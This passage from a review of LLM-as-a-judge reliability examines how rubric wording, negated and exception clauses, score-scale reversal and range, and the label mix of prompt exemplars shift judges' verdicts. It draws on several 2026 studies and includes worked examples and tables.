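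Adding irrelevant version numbers and review notes to the policy had the opposite effect. Of the 43 verdicts that changed, 35 went from SAFE to UNSAFE. The additions changed 10.5% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, 5.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Subtracting each judge's flip rate on identical reruns leaves roughly 4, 0, 3 and 1 percentage points. Although DeepSeek-V3.2 flipped no more often than on reruns, nine of its ten changed verdicts went from SAFE to UNSAFE. Weng and colleagues suggest that the judges treated the formal notes as a sign of strictness.

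These tests of direction compare the flips with an even split, but chance flips need not split evenly. If most borderline trajectories lean toward UNSAFE, most chance flips will go toward SAFE. However, this can't easily explain both results, since GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved toward SAFE after one edit and toward UNSAFE after the other. The samples are small, and two of the three results for putting safe conditions first only just reached significance. Even so, the results suggest that an edit can shift a judge's labels toward SAFE or UNSAFE without raising its flip rate.

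### Negated, conditional and exception clauses

Rubrics are full of phrases like "not without", "if" and "this does not apply when". Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested whether judges apply a rule consistently when only this structure changes. They wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, each in four forms and in both Korean and English. One criterion concerns the counsellor's final turn:

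- Affirmative: the counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn.
- Negated: the counsellor does not finish the final turn without summarising the conversation.
- Conditional: if the client has not said that no summary is needed, the counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn.
- Exception: the counsellor summarises the conversation in the final turn, but this does not apply if the client has said that no summary is needed.

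The affirmative and negated forms should produce the same verdict, and so should the conditional and exception forms. The judge answers "met", "violated" or "not applicable". Six low-cost models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged 60 real support dialogues, translated into Korean, and 144 short constructed cases.

On the Korean conversations, judges gave different verdicts to the affirmative and negated forms in 14.1% of cases with Korean rubrics and 12.1% with English rubrics. For the conditional and exception forms, the rates were 14.9% and 11.0%. Judges from different companies also disagreed with one another more often when the criterion wasn't a plain affirmative. Averaged over the other three forms, the odds of disagreement were 5.6 times as high.

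The study has no human labels, but if two criteria mean the same thing and a judge gives different verdicts on them, at least one verdict must be wrong. The average error rate across the two forms is therefore at least half the flip rate. For the affirmative and negated forms in Korean, that minimum is about 7%.

This argument holds only if the affirmative and negated forms are equivalent, which is doubtful for some pairs. Another criterion is that the counsellor asks about the client's situation before giving the first piece of advice. Its negated form is that the counsellor does not give that advice without having asked. If the counsellor gives no advice at all, the negated form is easy to read as met, since the counsellor did nothing it forbids, while the affirmative form looks inapplicable or even violated. The instructions call for "not applicable" when the relevant situation doesn't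 arise, which should settle the matter, but giving the two forms different verdicts here is a less serious mistake than confusing "met" with "violated".

The flip rates also include random variation between runs, because the judges ran at their default temperature and the researchers did not subtract the rate of flips on identical reruns. On the constructed cases with Korean rubrics, flips between equivalent forms ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 nano was also the least consistent judge on identical reruns, so wording can't account for all of its flips. Claude Sonnet 5.5 may have had an advantage, since a Claude model drafted all the materials and no person reviewed them before the test.

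The summary criterion gives the clearest evidence of a real misreading. Every conversation has a final turn, so the criterion's affirmative and negated forms are equivalent. In 25 combinations of judge and case, the verdict differed between these forms in Korean but not in English, and in 23 of the 25 the Korean negated form produced the verdict that differed from the others. In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote in its rationale that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but then applied the rule backwards and returned "violated".

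A developer who checked only whether that rationale described the conversation accurately would have found nothing wrong. Rationales can mislead in other ways too. In one case from Weng and colleagues, an agent republished material from a public health website, and human annotators labelled this safe under both standards. DeepSeek-V3.2 called it routine retrieval of public information under one wording and an unauthorised disclosure under two equivalent wordings. Each rationale sounds reasonable by itself. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges favoured responses labelled as recent or written by an expert, but almost never mentioned the labels in their rationales.

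It can also be unclear how plainly a person has to say something before an exception applies. In 36 of the constructed cases, the client only hinted at the situation that triggers the exception. For example, a client might say "I just don't know what to do any more", which may or may not count as a request for advice. Depending on the judge, between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading, in which a hint does not trigger the exception. Neither reading is simply correct, so the rubric would have to specify whether hints count.

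Negative criteria, which describe a flaw that should lower the score, can cause a similar confusion. If the criterion is "recommends an unsafe dose", a good answer must receive "not met", but a judge may give it a positive verdict because the answer is good. The grader prompt for HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians, includes an instruction to report whether the criterion is met, not whether the response is good, as reproduced in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). The judge prompt in *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, has several paragraphs on the same point. Developers presumably write such warnings because judges make this mistake, but neither prompt is evidence of how often they do.

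### Reversing what the criterion requires

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge reverses its verdict when the meaning of a criterion is reversed. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with responses from two small models, Gemma and Llama. For each conversation, they had another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite one criterion to require the opposite, and they checked the rewritten criteria by hand. The judge then applied both versions of the criterion to the same response. Its verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's.

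These figures may overstate the judges' errors, because a criterion can have two kinds of opposite. If the original criterion is "recommends seeing a doctor", one opposite is "does not recommend seeing a doctor". Exactly one of these is true of any response, so the verdict should always change. Another opposite is "recommends against seeing a doctor". A response that never mentions doctors fails both this version and the original, so a judge that returns "violated" twice is right both times. The researchers required only that the intended criterion be reversed, which allows either kind.

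The pattern of results suggests that many of the reversals were of the second kind:

| Verdicts on the original and the reversed criterion | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

No response can satisfy both a criterion and its opposite, so two "satisfied" verdicts are an error under either kind of reversal, but they occurred in only 0.8% and 3.1% of pairs. Nearly all the supposed failures were two "violated" verdicts, which are correct for a response that doesn't address the point. The judge was the same in both columns, so the gap between 16.8% and 32.2% must come largely from the responses. A cleaner test would use pairs in which exactly one version can be true. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) does this with moral dilemmas, where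 the two phrasings of a proposal have a known logical relation to a single question.

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that is old by 2026 standards. Another experiment in the paper suggests that it was a poor judge. Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it, and Qwen judged both. It marked 59% of the responses written to satisfy the criterion as satisfying it, but also 40% of those written to violate it. Some of the responses may not have done what Mistral-7B intended, although the researchers inspected the pairs. Responses that don't address the criterion are a less likely explanation here, because a response that omits a required point should fail and its counterpart should pass. The results are good evidence that this judge often failed to follow criteria, but weak evidence about the larger models developers now use.

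Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the response. The classifier performed well above chance, and words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as violated. They take this as a sign that phrasing influences verdicts. But criteria with such words may also describe things that small models tend to get wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that difficulty could explain the association.

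### How a judge can overreact to form and underreact to meaning

Moving a clause in the rubric can change a verdict, while changing what the rubric requires sometimes doesn't. One explanation is that the verdict depends not only on the criterion but also on how good the response seems overall, and perhaps on the rubric's phrasing.

A judge could give a response the same verdict after a criterion is reversed, yet change its verdict on another response after the criterion is merely reworded. Suppose each influence on the verdict adds to or subtracts from a total, and the judge returns "met" if the total is above zero. For a response that makes a strong impression, the impression might add 3 and the criterion 1. Reversing the criterion changes its contribution from +1 to −1, which lowers the total from 4 to 2, so the verdict is still "met". For another response, the impression might subtract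 0.8 while the criterion adds 1, for a total of 0.2. A rewording that subtracts 0.4 would lower that total to −0.2 and change the verdict.

The numbers are invented, and none of these studies measured such weights, but some documented errors are consistent with this explanation. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rubric that required text shown to the user to be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an answer in English because it matched the language of the user's request, which is a sensible rule in general but not the one in the rubric. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer for not calling a safeguard necessary, although the rubric did not require the answer to do so. Both models are much stronger than Qwen2.5-7B, so weak judges aren't the only ones that substitute a general standard for the written one.

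This would also explain why the switch from strict to lenient policies had such a large effect. An instruction to lean toward SAFE in doubtful cases applies to every trajectory, so it shifts every total in the same direction and moves many of them across the decision threshold. With a negated clause, however, the judge has to work out what the clause requires before applying it, and can get this wrong even when it has read the conversation correctly.

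## How score scales and level descriptions change scores

Even when a judge interprets the criteria correctly, the scale can affect the score it gives. A scale has at least four parts, though developers often treat it as a single setting.

| Part of the scale | Example of a change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0–5 becomes 0–10 | Scores double |
| Symbols for the levels | 1–5 becomes 3–7, or E–A | Responses keep their level under its new name |
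| Description of each level (scale anchor) | "5 = excellent" becomes "5 = flawless" | Fewer responses get a 5 |
| Order of the list | Level 5 comes first instead of level 1 | Nothing |

Changing a scale's range can also change its number of levels. If only whole numbers are allowed, moving from 0–5 to 0–10 raises the number of levels from 6 to 11, so a response that fell between two levels may now match one.

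### Reversing the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, changed which number goes with which description. "5 = excellent" becomes "1 = excellent", "1 = very poor" becomes "5 = very poor", and the criteria stay the same. The test has five steps:

1. The judge scores every response on the standard scale.
2. The judge scores the same responses on the reversed scale.
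3. A program converts each reversed score s back to the standard scale as 6 − s (or 11 − s on a scale from 1 to 10).
4. The judge scores everything on the standard scale again, which gives the repeat baseline.
5. The researchers subtract the share of standard and converted scores that match from the repeat baseline.

They call the result the deficit. It is the excess flip rate from the earlier sections.

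Suppose a response is good but has a minor flaw, and the judge gives it 4 on the standard scale. On the reversed scale, the same description is beside the number 2, so a judge that follows the descriptions will answer 2. The program converts this to 6 − 2 = 4, and the score stays the same. A judge that follows the numbers will answer 4 again, although 4 now means "poor". The program converts this to 6 − 4 = 2, so the score drops by two points.

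The test can't detect this problem in the middle of the scale because 3 converts to 3, so a judge that gave every response a 3 would pass.

Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. SummEval contains news summaries, BiGGen-Bench has a separate rubric for each task, and MT-Bench contains two-turn chats. JudgeBench and RewardBench contain pairs of responses, but the judges scored each response separately. All judges ran at temperature zero.

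| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench (1–10) | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
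| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Of the 35 deficits, 34 are positive and one is zero. Thirty exceed 0.02, the researchers' reference point for a practical effect, and 25 of these have a 95% interval entirely above zero. The MT-Bench figures aren't comparable with the others because MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale, on which two scores are less likely to match exactly.

The single zero is weak evidence that gpt-5.4 is unaffected. Most of the JudgeBench and RewardBench agreement rates for the last three judges in the table are multiples of one sixtieth, so these judges probably scored only about 60 items on each benchmark.

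Describing every level doesn't seem to solve the problem. The SummEval prompt describes only the two ends of the scale, "very poor" and "excellent", while BiGGen-Bench describes all five levels. The average deficit across the seven judges is about 0.09 on SummEval and 0.08 on BiGGen-Bench. But the tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

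What the judge assesses may matter more. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which they can check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they have something external to check. They call this a hypothesis, partly because safety was among the most affected capabilities on BiGGen-Bench even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

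### Why raw agreement misleads

On SummEval, reversing the score scale affected Gemma-4-31B more than gpt-5.4, after accounting for how much each judge's scores vary on identical reruns. Gemma-4-31B's standard scores matched its converted reversed-scale scores 80.8% of the time, and gpt-5.4's matched 81.9% of the time. On identical reruns, Gemma-4-31B's scores matched 97.7% of the time, compared with only 86.2% for gpt-5.4. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and about 4.2 points for gpt-5.4. Of the seven judges, Gemma-4-31B has the second-highest raw agreement but ranks sixth when they are ordered from smallest to largest drop.

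As in the rewording tests, a small deficit can come from a noisy judge. gpt-5.4's repeat baseline is below Bellibatlu and colleagues' cutoff of 0.90 on all five benchmarks, so its small deficits are less trustworthy than Gemma-4-31B's large ones.

The main results also measure baseline agreement between repeated runs only on the standard scale. In a check of gpt-4o-mini on part of SummEval, Kim and colleagues also reran the reversed scale. The judge's verdicts agreed 90.2% of the time between runs on the standard scale, 86.6% between runs on the reversed scale and 65.0% across the two scales. Using the average of the two same-scale rates as the baseline lowered the deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points, so noise on the reversed scale explains little of the deficit for this judge.

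Conflicting instructions may also explain some of the deficit. Under the standard SummEval prompt, the judge may assign "5 (top score)" only when flaws are hard to find, and must give 4 or below for even a minor flaw. A reversed prompt that kept these instructions would contradict itself. The researchers write that the prompts are identical "apart from the score scale", which leaves unclear whether they changed them.

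### Rankings and averaging

A leaderboard compares systems by their average scores, so it can stay the same while many individual scores change. Kim and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau. Without ties, tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. BiGGen-Bench has four systems, which make six pairs, so swapping one pair gives a tau of 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67, the figure for gpt-oss-120B. Five judges produced the same ranking in both directions, while gpt-4o-mini's tau was 0.29. The top system changed for two of the seven judges.

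On SummEval, tau ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, but identical reruns also reordered the systems. After subtracting that effect, only gpt-4o-mini showed a drop in tau above 0.03. Across all five benchmarks, the drop was exactly zero in 21 of 35 cases. Scoring errors affect preference labels more than leaderboards, because each label depends on the scores of two particular responses, while leaderboards average many scores and errors can cancel out.

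As a remedy, the researchers propose averaging the standard score with the converted score. Suppose a response deserves a 3, but the judge tends to choose a number one too high. It answers 4 on both scales, the second 4 converts to 2, and the average is the correct 3. Averaging gives the correct score only if the two errors are equal and opposite. If a judge followed only the numbers and so gave the same number s on both scales, every response would average 3, since (s + 6 − s) ÷ 2 = 3.

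Averaging improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. On the three benchmarks with labelled pairs, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations, and in nine of those the interval for the gain was above zero. However, averaging uses two runs, which can be better than one regardless of the scale's direction. It also creates half points, which break ties between responses.

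The fairer comparison is therefore with two runs in the same direction. Kim and colleagues made this comparison for four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. Mixing directions did not clearly beat both two standard runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, mixing was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two standard runs but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed runs. Averaging both directions makes the result depend less on the arbitrary choice of direction, but the evidence that it improves accuracy more than repeating one direction is weak.

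### Changing the range

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six judges scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. Raters could use fractions, so the narrower scales didn't limit how finely they could score. For example, a 7 out of 10 could be a 3.5 out of 5.

Their main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which rewards agreement on the scores themselves and not only on their order:

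ICC = (I − E) ÷ (I + (k − 1)E + (k ÷ n)(R − E))

Here I measures how much the items differ, R how much the raters' average scores differ, and E the remaining variation. All three are mean squares from an analysis of variance. There are k raters and n items. Suppose the human average for three responses is 1, 2 and 3, and the judges' average is 2, 3 and 4. An ordinary correlation would be 1. For the ICC, I is 2, R is 1.5 and E is 0, which gives 2 ÷ (2 + 0 + 1) = 0.67. The ICC is lower because the judges' average is one point higher than the human average for every response. The second measure is the average gap between human and judge scores as a fraction of the range. In this example it is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2.

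The table gives the ICC between the average of the twelve humans and the average of the six judges.

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral judgements) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
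| MT-Bench (chat) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Agreement was strongest on the 0–5 scale and weakest on 0–10, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The average gap was also smallest on 0–5 (0.111), followed by 0–100 (0.115) and 0–10 (0.122). These differences are small, and each benchmark contributes only 25 items. Agreement was strongest on 0–100 for STS-B and on 0–10 for MT-Bench. MT-Bench's grading protocol uses a ten-point scale, so the judges may have seen similar examples in training, although the study doesn't test this.

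The human ratings may also have contributed to the poor result on 0–10. The human panel was least reliable on that scale (an ICC of 0.941), while the panel of judges was most reliable on it (0.950). Most of the change in human reliability came from the six men, whose agreement with one another was 0.904 on 0–5 and 0.836 on 0–10. The six women's agreement hardly changed. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious about concluding that judges themselves work better on 0–5.

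Li, Zhao and colleagues also compared each judge's scores across the three scales. They used every item in the benchmarks and converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.958 on MoralChoice, 0.949 on ToxiGen and 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B scored 0.479. The judges ran at temperature 1, and this comparison didn't measure how much their scores vary when the same scale is used again, so some of the inconsistency on MT-Bench may be random variation between runs.

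### Changing the symbols, the order and the reference answer

The numbers used to label a scale can affect how well a judge agrees with human scores, even when the number of levels stays the same. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had models score the coherence of summaries on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. The rank correlation with human scores, which ignores uniform shifts, was 0.31 on 1–5, 0.26 on 2–6 and 0.43 on 3–7 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.47, 0.31 and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-14B. All the models were small, and giving unreadable replies the lowest score may account for part of the difference.

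Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also tested larger judges. They listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer labelled "Score 5". The table shows the share of scores on BiGGen-Bench that changed, compared with a prompt that listed the levels in order from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer.

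| Judge | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer, score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |

Most changes were small. When the prompt listed the levels from 5 to 1, the GPT-4o scores that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average. The flip rates also include any score changes that would occur from rerunning the same prompt, because there is no repeat baseline to subtract.

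As with rewording, comparing a judge's scores with human scores could miss these changes. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores on BiGGen-Bench, but their rank correlation with human scores went from 0.509 to 0.522.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as letters or a descending list, because these sometimes improved accuracy, but the improvements depended on the judge. Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with the reference scores on all four of the study's benchmarks and lowered Qwen3-8B's on all four. The researchers also advise against random order because they say it harms every judge, but GPT-4o's highest correlation with human scores on BiGGen-Bench came from random order (0.595, against 0.567 for the usual order). Since the best format differs between judges, a developer would have to test formats again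 after changing the model. Order may affect scores partly because judges favor certain positions in a list, which a later section covers.

The reference answer caused the most score changes for four of the five judges, but it also gives the judge new information, so a changed score may be a correction. A reference answer scored 5 generally gave the best or nearly the best correlation with human scores.

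References with lower scores are more worrying. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote reference answers that deserved a 1, 2, 3 or 4. When one of these was added to the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give responses scores close to the reference's. A reference that deserves a 2 can show what a 2 looks like, but it shouldn't pull unrelated responses toward 2. In training, such a pull would also shrink the differences between the scores of good and bad responses.

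### Preferred numbers and avoided extremes

One explanation is that judges have learned to prefer certain numbers. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four small models before and after training to follow instructions. When the models rated translations from 0 to 9, their scores were more spread out before this training and heavily concentrated around 8 after it. The trained models' scores were distributed similarly for different language pairs, even though the human scores differed. The trained models still usually agreed with humans better than the earlier versions did, so an even spread of scores doesn't show that a judge is good.

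Fujinuma's results suggest that the preference can be for the digit itself. The smaller Qwen2.5 models favoured 2 on both the 0–4 and 2–6 scales. Since 2 is the middle level on the first scale and the worst on the second, a consistent judgement of the summaries can't explain both results.

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured judges' preferences for particular numbers directly by asking them for random numbers. If a judge picks 4 with probability 0.4, twice the 0.2 expected from an even choice among five numbers, the paper's full correction halves the weight of 4 whenever that judge scores a text. The preferences differed between models and changed with the range of numbers and with the task described in the prompt.

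The correction helped on some tasks but not others. On sentence similarity, it raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.62 to 0.72, although most of the gain came from one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. On helpfulness, scored from 0 to 4, it made little difference. Four of the five judges gave most responses a 3, but they didn't pick 3 especially often when choosing at random, so the correction made it even more likely. A general tendency to pick certain numbers therefore can't explain every cluster of scores.

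Judges may also avoid the ends of a scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment. The prompt described all six levels, from 0 to 5. The judges gave too few 0s and 5s, typically scoring the worst drawings 1 and the best 4. Some of this is unavoidable, because an error on a drawing that deserves a 5 can only lower the score. But the same is true for vision models trained on such drawings, and their scores were much closer to the true distribution.

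A judge that compresses its scores by avoiding the extremes can still pass a scale-reversal test. For example, an excellent drawing might deserve 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The judge gives it 4 on the standard scale and 1 on the reversed scale, where 0 is best. The program converts that 1 back to 5 − 1 = 4, so the two scores match even though both are too low.

### Is reversal an unfair test?

Scales on which 1 is the best score are probably rare in judges' training text, although German schools use one. A judge might understand the level descriptions and still treat higher scores as better, as a person used to star ratings might. If so, its errors on a reversed scale would be weak evidence about its scores on a normal one.

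This objection is strongest against Kim and colleagues' claim that their results challenge the reliability of ordinary scores. The test shows that the numbers influence the judge when their descriptions conflict with a familiar convention. On a standard scale, the two agree, and following the convention may even help.

However, an unfamiliar scale should make scores less accurate, and for the four open-weight judges the reversed scale mostly didn't. Two reversed runs agreed better with the human ratings or labels than two standard runs in 10 of the 20 cases, and worse in the other 10. Most of the differences were small, but on RewardBench the reversed scale was ahead by about 2.7 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and 2.2 for gpt-oss-120B. Gemma-4-31B also had the largest deficit on that benchmark, so at least there, the changed scores can't simply be mistakes caused by an unfamiliar scale.

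## How examples in the prompt change verdicts

A level description such as "5 = excellent" states a standard in words. An exemplar, a worked example with its verdict, shows the standard applied to a case. Suppose a judge must decide whether short answers match a reference answer. Its prompt includes an exemplar in which the reference answer is "gets up", the response is "stands up again" and the verdict is "Yes". This can convey three things:

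- the output format: the reply is a single word
- the standard: a paraphrase counts as a match
- how often each verdict occurs: so far, every answer has been a "Yes"

Developers add examples to the prompt to show the judge what format to use and what standard to apply. They don't deliberately choose how often each verdict appears in those examples, but that frequency can bias the judge. Scored reference answers, covered in the previous section, can also bias the judge by pulling other scores toward their own.

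### How examples shift the probability of "yes"

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to favour whichever answer is most common among its examples, regardless of the item it is judging. Researchers first described it in ordinary classification tasks. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reported it in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) then reported that the mix of labels in the examples influenced a model's output more than whether those labels were correct.

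In a yes-or-no judge, the bias shifts the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which changes the verdict only on borderline answers. Suppose a judge without exemplars gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for one answer and 0.1 for another, and a set of mostly "yes" exemplars doubles the odds of "yes". For the first answer, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.33, a probability of 0.57, so the verdict changes to "yes". For the second, the probability rises only to 0.18, so the verdict stays "no".

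Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which Reif and Schwartz (2024) describe and test in *Beyond Performance*. The developer runs the prompt with a meaningless input such as "N/A", then divides each verdict's probability for a real item by its probability for the meaningless input. If the judge gives "N/A" probabilities of 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", it favours "yes" even without a real item to judge. A real item with probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no" then gets 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33, so the corrected verdict is "no".

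The correction worked poorly in their tests on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families. It made the bias substantially worse in models trained to follow instructions. Adding examples helped more. For the Llama 2 models, the spread in accuracy between labels, divided by average accuracy, was at least 0.6 with two examples or none and about 0.4 with eight. Using more than eight made little difference. A value of 0.4 is still large. For example, a model would have it if it was right on 98% of "yes" items and 42% of "no" items.

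### Four sets of examples for the same answers

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether a judge picks up this bias. A small model answered questions about short videos, and the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference answer. The judge received only text. Its verdict was "Yes" or "No", whichever had the higher probability.

The main test used 200 answers from NExT-QA, a benchmark whose reference answers are often phrases, and 200 from MSVD-QA, whose reference answers are mostly single words. The answers were identical under every prompt, so only the judge's exemplars could change the verdicts. Each prompt had four exemplars, with one, two or three labelled "Yes". Two annotators labelled the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. In the final labels, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers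 and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were accepted.

| Benchmark | "Yes" exemplars | Judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Agreement with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (set A) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (set B) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 69.5% |
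| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (set A) | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 63.0% |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (set B) | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 70.5% |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 67.5% |

When the prompt contained three "Yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the consensus rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With three "No" examples, it stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus rate on both datasets.

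The agreement column, which follows from the error counts, barely reflects this. On both benchmarks, agreement for the skewed set falls between that of the two balanced sets, because the extra wrong acceptances replaced wrong rejections. A developer choosing between the skewed set and balanced set A by agreement alone would have chosen the skewed one. Cohen's kappa would have helped little, since on NExT-QA it was 0.195 for the skewed set and the counts imply about 0.17 for balanced set A. Agreement was low throughout, however, so these results don't show that a judge can agree closely with people and still produce biased labels.

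### Why the shift might go only one way

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased toward "Yes". Mostly "Yes" examples would add to that bias and change many borderline verdicts to "Yes", while mostly "No" examples would first have to cancel it. This remains an interpretation, because they did not record the judge's probabilities.

Their other results fit the explanation on only one benchmark, MSVD-QA. With no exemplars, the judge accepted 77.7% of answers in the full MSVD-QA test set, well above the 63.5% that the consensus accepted in the sample. On NExT-QA it accepted 55.1%, close to the consensus of 56.5%, so it showed no obvious lean, yet acceptance rose more there than on MSVD-QA.

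The asymmetry could also depend on the answers being judged. Suppose a judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for six answers, 0.4 for three and 0.05 for one, and accepts those above 0.5. Doubling the odds of "yes" flips the three at 0.4. Halving the odds flips none, because the answers at 0.95 fall only to about 0.90. The judge accepts six of the ten answers before either change, and the asymmetry doesn't require a general lean toward "yes". On a dataset with many answers just above 0.5, the same judge would be more sensitive to "No" exemplars.

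On the full MSVD-QA test set, the judge accepted 66% to 68% of answers when given any of the three sets of examples without a "Yes" majority, about ten percentage points less than with no examples. The researchers nevertheless conclude that label bias can raise a benchmark score but not lower it. The drop may be a correction, since the judge was so lenient without examples, but a developer who added them halfway through a project would still see a lower score.

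### How strong the evidence is

Only one exemplar set was skewed toward acceptance, so something else about its four examples could have caused the jump. It also had one question about causes, two about the order of events and one descriptive question, while the other sets had two about causes, one about order and one descriptive. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference can't explain so large a jump because acceptance differed by only about nine points between question types. However, that figure compares the questions being judged, so it doesn't show how much the questions in the exemplars affect acceptance.

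Their tests with a single exemplar are more relevant. Acceptance rates on NExT-QA averaged 61.0% with a "Yes" exemplar and 55.9% with a "No" exemplar. On MSVD-QA, the averages were 78.4% and 71.0%. One of the two "Yes" exemplars came from a set with the usual question mix, and it produced higher acceptance than either "No" exemplar on both benchmarks. This suggests that a "Yes" exemplar raises acceptance, but the evidence is weak because there were only two exemplars of each kind, and acceptance on MSVD-QA differed by 12 points between the two "No" exemplars.

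The choice of example can change verdicts considerably even when the number of examples is fixed. Across five prompts, each with a different single example, acceptance on NExT-QA ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. Adding the most favourable example raised the score by 16.1 points, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers therefore recommend averaging over at least four draws of examples.

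Some of the 18 points may not come from the judge. In these full test runs, the model that wrote the answers also saw the examples, and the researchers believe the examples affected the length of its answers. It is hard to tell how much this contributed, because the same examples did not change the 200 sampled answers on each benchmark.

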